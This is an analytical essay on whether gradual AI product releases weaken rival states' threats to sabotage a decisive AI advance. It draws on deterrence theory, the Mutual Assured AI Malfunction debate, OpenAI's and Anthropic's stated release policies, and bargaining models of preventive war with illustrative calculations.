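# Gradual AI Releases and the Credibility of Rivals' Threats to Stop a Decisive Advance

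## How a state might deter a rival's AI project

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually release their systems in a series of modest improvements. OpenAI calls its policy of doing this iterative deployment, and defends it partly by arguing that society needs time to adjust. Rival governments watch these releases and may be adjusting to them as well.

Suppose a government has decided never to let a rival state reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If such a system were about to appear suddenly, the government might sabotage the project or threaten war over it. But suppose the rival's progress comes through twenty ordinary product launches over several years. Each model is somewhat better than the last at tasks such as writing software or planning experiments, and some of the government's own citizens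 start using it. No adviser would have recommended an attack over any single launch. By the twentieth, the rival may be close to superintelligence, and perhaps nobody on either side still believes that the government will act.

Whether gradual releases really have this effect is an open question. It turns on what makes a threat believable in the first place.

### What makes a threat work

Deterrence means discouraging someone, usually a state, from doing something unwanted. In *Understanding Deterrence*, a survey for the American research institute RAND, Mazarr (2018) draws three conditions for success from several decades of scholarship. The state being deterred must not want the forbidden thing too strongly. It must understand what the threatening state forbids and what will follow if it goes ahead. And it must believe that the threatening state is able and willing to carry out the threat.

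"Credibility" refers to that last belief, which the threatened side holds. A government fully resolved to strike can still fail to deter an opponent that doubts its resolve. Mazarr's examples of unclear threats are Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990. The United States had not said plainly beforehand that it would fight, which left North Korea and Iraq room to persuade themselves that they could seize territory before anyone responded decisively.

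A red line is a declared or understood limit that, if crossed, triggers the threatened response. Freedman (2021) writes in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* that red lines work best when they are unambiguous and long-standing, protect vital interests, and are backed by clear messages and known capabilities. Freedman is more doubtful about threats that governments make hurriedly for a one-off situation. A threat against a rival's AI project looks more like the hurried kind, since no state has decades of practice at making one.

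Deterrence by denial makes the forbidden act unlikely to succeed, as when a defender stations enough troops in the path of an invasion to defeat it. Deterrence by punishment threatens a severe penalty for the act, such as economic sanctions or nuclear escalation. Mazarr reports that most classic studies find denial more reliable. An aggressor may doubt that the defender would carry out a punishment that also puts the defender at risk.

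Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, separates deterrence from what he calls compellence. A state deters by drawing a line and waiting, which leaves the first move to the other side. It compels by getting the other side to stop or undo something already under way, which means acting first, setting a deadline and specifying how far back the other side has to go. The distinction matters for AI, where development never stops. Telling a rival not to begin some kind of AI research is deterrence, but telling it to shut down research that it began last spring is compellence, which is harder. A state that lets an advance pass may therefore be left with only the harder demand.

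### Salami tactics

Schelling gives the example of a child whose parent has forbidden him to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and dips his feet, which is not quite going in. The parent allows this, so he stands up, which makes him no wetter. Then he wades at the same depth, and then a little deeper. Soon the parent is shouting at him not to swim too far out. Each step was barely worse than the one the parent had just allowed.

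Salami tactics are a way of reaching a forbidden goal through steps that are each too small to provoke the response that the whole would provoke. The term goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of cutting away his opponents' parties in slices. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) defines the idea more strictly by four features: the two sides have a lasting rivalry, one side changes the facts without the other's consent, each change is too limited to justify major retaliation, and more changes may follow. Maass's examples include China's patrols and construction in the South China Sea and Russia's seizures of territory in Georgia and Ukraine.

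Maass also models the rival's choice after each step. The rival accepts the step if it would lose more by retaliating to try to reverse the step than it could expect to save in present and future influence.

Splitting an advance into small steps can prevent retaliation if the rival considers each step separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival would lose 20 units of influence from the whole advance, and that retaliation always succeeds but loses the rival 5 units whenever it retaliates. It would retaliate against a single leap, because it would lose 5 units instead of 20. If the advance comes in twenty steps that each take 1 unit, the rival would lose more by retaliating against any one step than by accepting it, so it never retaliates and loses all 20. But if it believes the first step will lead to the other nineteen, it should retaliate at once, because all 20 units are at stake.

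The rival's expectation of what comes next matters as much as the size of the step, and Maass lists a low fear of further encroachment among the conditions that favour gradual tactics. These tactics can also fail. Schelling mentions the Soviet Union's gradual build-up in Cuba, which went on for a long time until it reached a limit that Moscow had apparently not seen.

### Why a state might want to stop an AI project

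Governments do not normally threaten to attack foreign software companies. The case for doing so rests on the idea of a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist the state that holds it. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the leading state be able to get its way through every form of power, and adds that it must be able to keep that position indefinitely.

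Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the usual reasoning for how AI would produce such a lead. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. AGI would automate most or all labour. Large numbers of such systems working together would greatly speed up economic and technological progress, and a big enough lead in both would become a military lead.

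*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is more specific about the military capabilities, listing missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, new kinds of drones and highly destructive cyberweapons. It puts more weight on how quickly the leading state could produce new weapons than on any single weapon. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would do little to reassure rivals such as Russia.

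Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of this line of argument, point out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, and a lead of a few months hardly sounds decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja respond by pointing to fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They call this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from research in which AI merely assists people. The first state to achieve it might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. That state might also lose control of the AI it had built, which would give even its allies a reason to object.

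Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the AI race would bring complete domination. For deterrence, though, what governments believe matters more than whether it is true. They also count preventive war among the dangers of a race, because a state that thinks AGI confers a decisive advantage has an incentive to attack before its adversary gets it. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that such a state could even accept a risk of nuclear war to preserve its sovereignty.

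### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, turns this incentive into a theory of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper describes a regime in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. It calls this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

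China and the United States would each threaten the other's AI project. Russia has perhaps the strongest motive to interfere, because its own programme is too weak to catch up.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible measures as a ladder of escalation. The first rung is espionage, by which a state learns how far the rival project has come. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that is not enough, a state can openly launch cyberattacks, for instance on a data center's cooling or power supply. The last two rungs are physical strikes on data centers and then wider conflict between the states.

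Hendrycks and Khoja think this kind of deterrence is feasible, at least for now. Frontier data centers are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI laboratories is lax by the standards of a capable intelligence service, and a powerful state could block the supply chain for advanced chips at certain points for months or years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the default, the situation AI powers are already in. The argument is that states have both a motive to stop a rival's bid for dominance and the tools to do it, so anyone making such a bid must already take the risk of sabotage into account, even without a treaty or announcement. The paper also recommends ways to make the situation more stable, but whether those are wise is a separate question. MAIM's informal basis matters for gradual releases because a threat that no government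 has formally issued exists only in what each side expects of the other, and those expectations can presumably weaken without anyone withdrawing the threat.

MAIM would also deter differently from mutual assured destruction, under which states threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, they threaten to disable a rival's project before it is finished, which is closer to denial than to punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defiance would leave the state worse off, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face growing pressure. The reply has some force, but only if the state expects its rivals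 to escalate. If it expects them to do nothing, it can also skip most of the protection.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine much the same arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage". They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They say the threat alone might keep AI progress slow, but they think the arrangement is stable only while states can see into and damage one another's projects. They also consider thinking on the subject immature. The debate has continued, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several contributions to it, including a commentary on MAIM by Mazarr.

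### From small releases to a weaker threat

The participants in this debate mostly ask whether states could make such a threat believable at all. The worry about iterative deployment is that a threat which was once believable might fade. For gradual releases to have that effect, five things would have to be true:

1. The releases come in small steps, none of which would justify a response by itself.
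2. The rival state sees them and takes them as a guide to how far the other side's AI has come.
3. The rival's reaction to each step weakens as the steps repeat, which is called habituation.
4. Its threat to act against the final, decisive advance loses credibility as a result.
5. The final advance resembles the earlier ones closely enough for the habit to carry over.

No one seems to have argued for this whole chain of reasoning in print. Its steps come from the study of deterrence and the dispute over MAIM, and combining them is an inference. The inference is fragile because the threat remains credible if any one step fails.

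A developer might make a large jump in a single release and alarm everyone. It might keep its strongest models to itself, and its public launches would then be a poor guide to its progress. A rival may also react more strongly to repeated releases, an effect called sensitization. Maass notes that repeated encroachments can make an adversary more alert to the pattern.

A weaker reaction does not necessarily make a threat less credible. Mazarr reports that later research has mostly discredited an assumption Cold War strategists often made, that a state which let one challenge pass would lose its reputation everywhere. According to that research, leaders tend to ask whether a state would act in the case at hand. If so, China's silence about a better chatbot would be weak evidence of what it would do to stop superintelligence. However, some studies find that a state's recent dealings with an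 adversary affect how it judges the risk, and a long run of AI releases between the same two powers is such a case.

A rival's threat to stop an AI project could lose credibility in two ways. The rival's officials may have grown used to AI progress and lost the will to act, in which case the developer's government is right to discount the threat. Or the officials may be as determined as ever but quiet, and the developer's government reads their silence as consent. The second case is more dangerous, because the developer's government goes ahead believing it is safe, and the rival sabotages or strikes the project anyway.

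Whether the final advance will resemble earlier releases is perhaps the hardest condition to judge beforehand. If it arrives as another product launch, a government used to such launches may treat it like the rest. But it could instead take the form of fully automated research inside a company, with no launch, and it is far from clear that years of watching products would have dulled anyone's reaction to that.

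Gradual AI releases can weaken a rival's threat to stop a decisive advance even if nobody intends them to. Maass describes salami tactics as deliberate, so a company that releases a model to earn money, or to let society adjust, is not using them. But in his model the rival responds to its own costs and to what it expects next, regardless of the other side's intent. Releases with no strategic purpose may be better than deliberate salami tactics at keeping the rival from expecting larger moves. States that use these tactics try to make each move look legitimate and limited, or present it as the work of private citizens, while a private company's product launch needs no such disguise. However, Maass observes that leaders in a long rivalry tend to overestimate the other side's ambitions, and such leaders could mistake an ordinary release schedule for a deliberate campaign.

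## What developers say about gradual release

OpenAI has explained its release policy several times since 2019. It first described gradual release as a precaution with one language model, and later justified it with a broader view of how AGI would arrive.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had learned to predict the next word of a text, so it could write a few paragraphs of passable prose. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI feared people would use that version to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam, so it released only a much smaller one. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

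Three more releases followed. According to OpenAI's six-month follow-up, the February model had 124 million parameters, the May model 355 million and the August model 774 million. OpenAI wanted the pauses to give people time to examine each model and discuss its effects before the next one came out. Some researchers did so, including a team at Cornell that found 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said that such findings, or signs of misuse, could still change its plans for the largest version.

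OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. By then other developers had released larger models, so there was little reason left to withhold it. OpenAI kept to its staged release plan anyway, to give developers of more powerful systems a complete example.

When OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2, it had already built the largest, and it published the largest version's test scores that same day. A rival government following the staged release therefore knew from the start how capable the final model would be. Under OpenAI's later practice of iterative deployment, that government sees each system without knowing how capable the next several will be.

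### From one model to a general policy

In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the broader policy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He preferred a gradual transition to AGI over a sudden one, and proposed to achieve it by releasing successively more powerful systems as the company built them. He wanted to avoid situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. A sudden arrival of AGI would be such a situation, because nobody would have had practice with similar systems.

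Altman did not expect the whole transition to be gradual, though. He thought AGI might become able to speed up its own development, and that the last stages would probably go quickly even if the early ones were slow. AGI speeding up its own development is close to the fully automated research that worries Hendrycks and Khoja. A rival government that believed Altman would not expect this to look like another product launch.

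In March 2025, OpenAI set out a theory behind gradual release in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of AI progress. On the discontinuous view, AI systems solve toy problems until one of them suddenly changes the world, and the only way to prepare is to treat today's weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. On the continuous view, the first AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI says it used to hold the discontinuous view and now holds the continuous one. The change predates the document, since Altman had already called the first AGI a point on a continuum in 2023.

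By April 2026, Altman was describing iterative deployment partly as a means of defence. In *Our principles*, he writes that society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it. For example, if models become good at finding weaknesses in software, people should quickly use them to secure important systems. He adds that this is not OpenAI's only safety strategy.

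OpenAI does not promise in any of these texts to release everything. Altman wrote in 2023 that the company would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. The 2025 post lists alternatives, such as restricting a model to trusted users or releasing a technology the AI developed instead of the AI itself.

### The dispute over GPT-2

The 2025 post uses GPT-2 as its example of the discontinuous view, explaining OpenAI's caution in 2019 as practice for a sudden leap to AGI. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later headed policy research at the company, disputed this. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage said nobody had based the decision on expecting such a leap. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, an approach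 it now calls iterative deployment.

The 2019 documents support Brundage's account. They describe OpenAI's worries about deceptive and abusive text and do not mention AGI arriving suddenly. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but Altman partly agreed with Brundage a year later, when he credited GPT-2 with leading the company to iterative deployment. He still called the original worry misplaced.

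That judgment relies on hindsight. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, before anyone understood what people might do with it. A developer cannot take back a model published in that form. The concern about misuse turned out to be unfounded, but releasing the model in stages let OpenAI find this out more safely.

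Brundage's larger complaint was that a company that remembers its past caution as a mistake will put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to delay the next model. It will keep shipping until they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Officials in a rival state who wanted to act against an American AI project might face the same burden with their own colleagues, and each harmless release would make it harder to meet.

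### How gradual release is supposed to help

OpenAI argues that developers should learn from how people use their systems. Altman said in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it was hard to plan without that experience. Once the public has a system, the developer can see how people misuse it and where it fails, and can build better safeguards into the next one.

Gradual release works only to the extent that the next system resembles the current one. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method is best suited to very frequent releases with minor changes, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from their predecessors. Mowshowitz names several that felt like jumps, including GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

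Altman's second argument, made in 2023, is that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, try the systems themselves, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. It also lets them work out what they want from AI while the stakes are fairly low. For these purposes, the time between releases matters more than the size of each advance. The argument applies outside the United States too, since a ministry in Beijing can watch American releases and adjust its policies just as one in Washington can.

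OpenAI also wants people to have the benefits of AI as they become available. Altman links wide access to better research and decentralised power, and he wrote in 2026 that the alternative is for a handful of companies to control superintelligence. This is a reason to share AI widely, but not specifically to release it in small steps, because a company could share a very large advance just as widely.

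Frequent releases are also good for business, though OpenAI hardly discusses this in these texts. People pay to use its models, and Mowshowitz notes that ChatGPT greatly increased the money and attention available to the company. The technology news site The Decoder, in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* (2025), says the continuous view fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of the company, told Nolan that the 2025 post felt like marketing. Mowshowitz, more generously, thinks OpenAI releases models mainly for business reasons and that safety considerations happen to support the same policy for now.

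The two sets of reasons may eventually conflict. A new model might be very profitable when society has barely absorbed the last one, and a company that wanted to give society time to adjust would then have to wait. Commercial motives can also work against the calm that OpenAI hopes for, because a company that wants customers to upgrade has reason to present each model as a breakthrough, and foreign officials hear the same announcements.

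### Gradual steps at full speed

The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out a gap in Altman's 2023 argument soon after it appeared. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten, he says that a developer that really wanted society to adjust would release one system, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. Alexander says nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these. He considers OpenAI gradual only in that it was not doing a great deal of research in secret and then releasing it all at once.

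Suppose a developer improves its models at a steady rate and will reach a dangerous capability in four years. If it works in secret and releases only once, at the end, society encounters all of that progress at once. If it releases a model every six months, society has three and a half years to get used to weaker versions. That is a real benefit, but the dangerous capability still arrives in the fourth year unless the developer also waits between steps of development.

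Alexander thought OpenAI's work was bringing superintelligence closer. In early 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus put its arrival at 2031, compared with around 2043 a year earlier. Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted, but even a smaller shift would leave less time to learn how to control such systems.

He had not asked OpenAI for a reply, so he guessed at several. A developer with a two-year lead might do better to use it later, when models are dangerous enough for researchers to learn more from them. Rapid research now might use up the easy software improvements, so later progress would depend on ever larger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Or a fairly weak system might do something frightening, and governments would respond while there was still time.

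Alexander was sceptical of all three. Competitors had caught up with earlier leaders within months, and the safety researchers he had talked to already had all the work they could handle. Every version of the plan also relied on companies and governments behaving well later. Still, the argument about a frightening incident is relevant here, because it implies that gradual release would make governments react more strongly to AI advances instead of getting used to them.

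In a March 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman said that the safest outcome would be for AGI to start soon and then develop slowly. If he is right, moving fast now might be compatible with wanting a gradual transition. But he did not explain how an early start would guarantee slow development afterward, and a year earlier he had expected the final stages to go quickly. In December 2025, he told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that the rate of change worried him, and that one could imagine OpenAI failing to give people time to adapt (Fortune, 2025).

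Speed would also matter to a rival government, even if each step were small, because rapid releases leave it little time to work out what each one means before the next arrives.

### Where Anthropic differs

While OpenAI was afraid of surprising society with an advance it had kept secret, Anthropic was more afraid that showing an advance would encourage others to go faster. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company says that it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic also generally did not publish its capabilities research, and was careful about demonstrating what its best models could do, because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

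A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum claims, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only second-best models. The critic says Anthropic later advanced the frontier with Claude 3 Opus and its successors without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

More recently, Anthropic has come closer to Alexander's position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His proposal is about how fast the advances come, whether or not anyone outside the company sees them, while OpenAI's doctrine is mainly about when the public sees each one.

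Google DeepMind's position is less clear. OpenAI's 2019 timeline records that DeepMind discussed GPT-2 and the importance of norms for publishing such models, but this does not show whether DeepMind shares either company's view.

### Do developers mean to lull their rivals?

A company could release AI gradually to make foreign governments complacent. If that were OpenAI's aim, its public statements would probably reassure those governments, or at least avoid provoking them.

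The texts on gradual release are mostly addressed to readers other than rivals. In 2019 OpenAI addressed AI researchers, whom it wanted to debate publication norms, and urged governments to monitor the progress of AI capabilities more systematically. In 2023 Altman wrote about people, policymakers and institutions. He also said that major world governments should have insight into training runs above a certain size, but did not name those governments. Both proposals could leave a rival better informed about American AI, which would make little sense if the aim were to surprise it. The 2025 post is for people concerned with AI safety, including those who disagree with the company. In 2026 Altman addressed society in general, and expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects before going further.

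None of the four texts names China. Altman warned in 2023 that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, and the 2025 post mentions authoritarian regimes pulling ahead of democratic ones. OpenAI does not discuss sabotage in any of the texts, or the possibility that another state might threaten to stop its work.

OpenAI is far less restrained when it writes to the American government. In March 2025, days after the safety post, its vice president for global affairs sent policy proposals to the White House. Lehane (2025) describes a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030, warns that the American lead is narrowing, and asks for a plan to ensure that American-led AI prevails. The proposals would bar China and a few countries aligned with it from using what OpenAI calls democratic AI systems. OpenAI published a summary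 on its website the same day, with a link to the full text.

Anthropic is equally open about the rivalry. Its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, calls for tighter chip export controls so that the United States and its allies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Even while arguing for a slower pace, Amodei insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes him on this point and disagrees, arguing that the United States should pause its research and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

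A developer that hoped to lull Beijing would be unlikely to publish such statements. The developers may be exaggerating. Lehane was writing to an administration that had made American dominance in AI its official policy, and he quoted the order establishing that policy on the first page. But even exaggerated statements are unlikely to reassure the Chinese officials who read them.

The best evidence of an intent to soothe is Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. It fairly describes how most people have become used to remarkable AI systems after some initial shock, as "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." Altman ends by hoping that humanity will pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully." In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a commentator for the newsletter Faster, Please! reads the essay as an attempt to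 make radical change seem digestible. The commentator has an American audience in mind, since a recent survey had found that only 17% of the American public viewed AI positively. Altman also says that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any one country, which might reassure foreign readers, but not those who had also seen Lehane's proposals.

In the Lex Fridman interview, Altman gave nearly the opposite purpose. He said OpenAI had told the world about each GPT model partly to make people pay attention to the progress and take AGI seriously, so that they could decide how to govern it before they had to rush. He also wanted to avoid shocking anyone. When Fridman replied that the releases still felt like leaps to outsiders, Altman conceded that OpenAI might be getting this wrong and should perhaps release models in even smaller steps. He seems to want people to be alert but not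 alarmed, and a government may not be able to stay that way for years.

OpenAI intends people to get used to AI and has said so repeatedly. In these texts, it never extends that aim to rival governments, and its talk of prevailing over China would work against such an aim. Public statements cannot rule out a private motive, but profit, competition and a sincere belief in learning from use are enough to explain the releases. Showing that OpenAI also meant to lull its rivals would require evidence such as internal planning papers that list foreign complacency as a benefit.

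## When a series of small steps goes unanswered

A rival might let every release pass even if no developer wants to lull it. In Maass's account of salami tactics, a rival that judges each small step by itself may never retaliate, while one that foresees the whole series should retaliate at once. Its decision also depends on how soon the losses will come and whether the state pulling ahead can offer anything in return for being left alone. Political scientists have studied both questions in work on preventive war, in which a state attacks before its opponent grows stronger.

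### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states that know each other's strength sometimes fail to agree on a peaceful division of what they are fighting over. War destroys some of it, so there should be a division that leaves both sides better off than fighting would. Powell argues that no court or police force can hold states to an agreement, so each has to consider whether the other will still want to keep it later, and a state that is growing stronger may well not.

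Suppose that AI is making one state stronger than its rival. The advancing state wants the rival to leave its AI projects alone, and it can offer concessions, such as a share of the economic gains or a retreat in some territorial dispute. The rival can accept, or it can use force while it still has a good chance of success. Its choice depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the share of everything at stake that the advancing state could expect to win by force.
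- *d*, the discount factor, is the value of a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit now. If *d* is 0.95 and a period is a year, next year's benefits count for 95% of this year's.
- *k* is the cost of a conflict to each side, as a fraction of everything at stake.

Let *p* be 0.4 today and *k* be 0.1. If the rival acts now, it expects to win 0.6 and lose 0.1 in the conflict, which leaves it with 0.5. The advancing state has to offer at least that much to keep the peace. While it is still weak, it can offer as much as all the benefits for a time. But once it is strong, it can take a larger share by force, minus what it would lose in the conflict. It cannot credibly promise to settle for less than that, and the rival knows it. The most the rival can get by waiting is therefore what remains after subtracting the advancing state's later share, which is discounted because it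 lies in the future. If the remainder is below 0.5, no offer will satisfy the rival.

In symbols, no bargain is possible if, for some number of periods *n*,

*dⁿ × p(t+n) − p(t) > k + dⁿ × k*

The left side is the growth in the advancing state's strength, after discounting. The right side is the losses from conflict that the two states could avoid by bargaining. Powell's own condition compares one period with the next, while Krainin (2015) covers shifts in power that build up over many periods. The application to AI releases is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

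The problem of the worthless promise does apply to AI. The United States could announce that it will never use AI to threaten another country's survival, but *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a government secretly planning such a threat would make the same announcement, and would gain even more than a sincere one from avoiding an attack in the meantime. It would also willingly make large sacrifices to show goodwill if they led to dominance. And a sincere government may change its mind once it has overwhelming power, or lose office to people with other aims.

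### Small steps and slow progress

Suppose *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in a single period. The left side of the condition is then 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.36, and the right side is 0.1 + 0.095, or 0.195. Because the left side is larger, the rival acts. The table compares this jump with more gradual increases to 0.8.

| How *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | *d* | Discounted growth in strength | Cost a bargain could save | Result |
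|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one period | 0.95 | 0.360 | 0.195 | The rival acts |
| In four equal steps, each judged alone | 0.95 | 0.075 at most | 0.195 | The rival lets each step pass |
| In four equal steps, judged together | 0.95 | 0.252 | 0.181 | The rival acts at the start |
| In ten equal steps, judged together | 0.95 | 0.079 | 0.160 | A bargain exists |
| In ten equal steps, judged together | 0.99 | 0.324 | 0.190 | The rival acts at the start |

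None of the four steps is worth a conflict by itself, but a rival that looks ahead and adds them up acts before the first step, when the advancing state has gained nothing yet. The rival does not have to foresee the whole series, since the first three steps together are enough to justify a conflict (0.200 against 0.186).

The ten-step path is different because it takes longer. Suppose a period is a year, and a developer replaces one large annual release with four quarterly ones, while *p* still climbs from 0.4 to 0.8 within the year. The rival discounts the end of the year as before, so the comparison is still 0.36 against 0.195, and the rival acts. Scott Alexander complained that OpenAI was taking small steps without slowing down. He was thinking of how society adjusts, but the difference between taking smaller steps and slowing down also matters to a rival government.

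Slow progress helps because it gives the advancing state more time to make concessions while it is still willing to make them, and because it delays the rival's losses. A patient rival, such as a government that plans for the next generation rather than the next election, is harder to buy off, so progress has to be slower. With *d* at 0.95, a bargain is possible only if a steady rise takes at least seven periods. With *d* at 0.99, the rise has to take at least 34.

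Powell describes a second route to war, in which a state could deter its opponent indefinitely but finds the expense of a long contest unbearable. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanently staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or produce some form of dictatorship at home. A state that had to spend heavily on AI every year just to keep up might come to think the same way.

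Progress may also be uneven. Krainin finds that a shift in power can cause a war only after some delay. In the example, suppose that *p* stays at 0.4 for nine periods and leaps to 0.8 in the tenth. The rival has no reason to act at first, but it has one once the leap is six periods away. Altman's 2023 forecast of a slow start and a fast finish resembles this path. A rival that shared his expectation might not respond to years of product launches and still intend to act before the end.

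### Giving way with open eyes

A rival can also foresee a series of small losses and accept them. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide territory, where holding more territory makes a state more likely to win a war. In each period, one state takes what it wants, and the other either accepts the new border or fights to reverse it. Fearon shows that they never fight if a small gain in territory always brings only a small gain in strength.

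The state making the demands takes just enough each time to leave the other indifferent between fighting and giving way. The other state knows that more demands will follow, but it gives way because fighting would be no better and it can enjoy its remaining territory in peace for another period. The more the other state cares about the future, the smaller each demand has to be. If territory adds a lot to military strength, the process can continue until the weaker state has almost nothing left.

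This looks like salami tactics, but nobody has been deceived. Unlike in the four-step example, Fearon's expanding state chooses its own pace, so it can keep each demand small enough for the other side to tolerate. An AI developer would need similar control over how fast its country's power grew, and its release schedule does not provide that control. The schedule depends mainly on what its researchers have achieved and what its customers will buy.

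Fearon's result also fails if strength jumps at some point, as it might when a state captures a mountain pass. Powell shows that the states may then fight just before the jump, although the jump has to be fairly large if war is costly. Fully automated AI research could cause such a jump. A government might tolerate a rival's long series of better chatbots and coding tools but refuse to let it fully automate AI research.

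### Uncertainty about where the series leads

The analysis so far assumes that the rival knows how far *p* will rise, but no real government does. Suppose the rival gives the four-step rise a 30% chance and otherwise expects *p* to stay at 0.4. The expected end point is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.52. The discounted growth in strength is 0.024, below the 0.181 needed for the rival to act, so it waits. Using an average seems reasonable because the general condition in Powell (2004) allows for random shifts in power. With the other numbers unchanged, the rival would act only if it thought the rise more than about 78% likely.

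Few governments are likely to be that sure. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists several doubts an adversary of the United States might have: whether AI can produce a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. A government that thought each of these had a two-in-three chance of being true, independent of the others, would put the chance of all three at about 30%. It might also expect to catch up later, which would make the loss temporary.

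Waiting can harm the rival because its doubts may clear up too late for acting to be worthwhile. If it becomes certain of the four-step path after the first step, when *p* is 0.5, the case for acting is almost exactly balanced, with 0.186 on each side. If it needs two steps to be convinced, *p* is already 0.6, and the comparison is 0.122 for acting against 0.190 for holding back. By then, so much of the rise is over that stopping the rest is no longer worth a conflict.

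A threat to stop an AI project can therefore lose credibility even though the rival's officials may be as alarmed as ever, because they have less left to protect. The advancing state would then be right to discount the threat, at least while it expects the remaining steps to be small. A larger final step could restore the rival's reason to act. For example, if *p* went from 0.6 to 0.9 in one period, the comparison would be 0.255 against 0.195.

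Powell's account of the 1930s shows how abruptly such a period of waiting can end. Soon after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, was ready to believe that this and a takeover of the Sudeten Germans "may only be the first step in a German expansion eastwards," but he advised against rushing to conclusions. Britain and France went on making larger concessions, hoping one would satisfy Hitler. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became increasingly confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. They went to war partly because they had learned more about their opponent, and their earlier concessions had been a poor guide to how they would act once they knew more.

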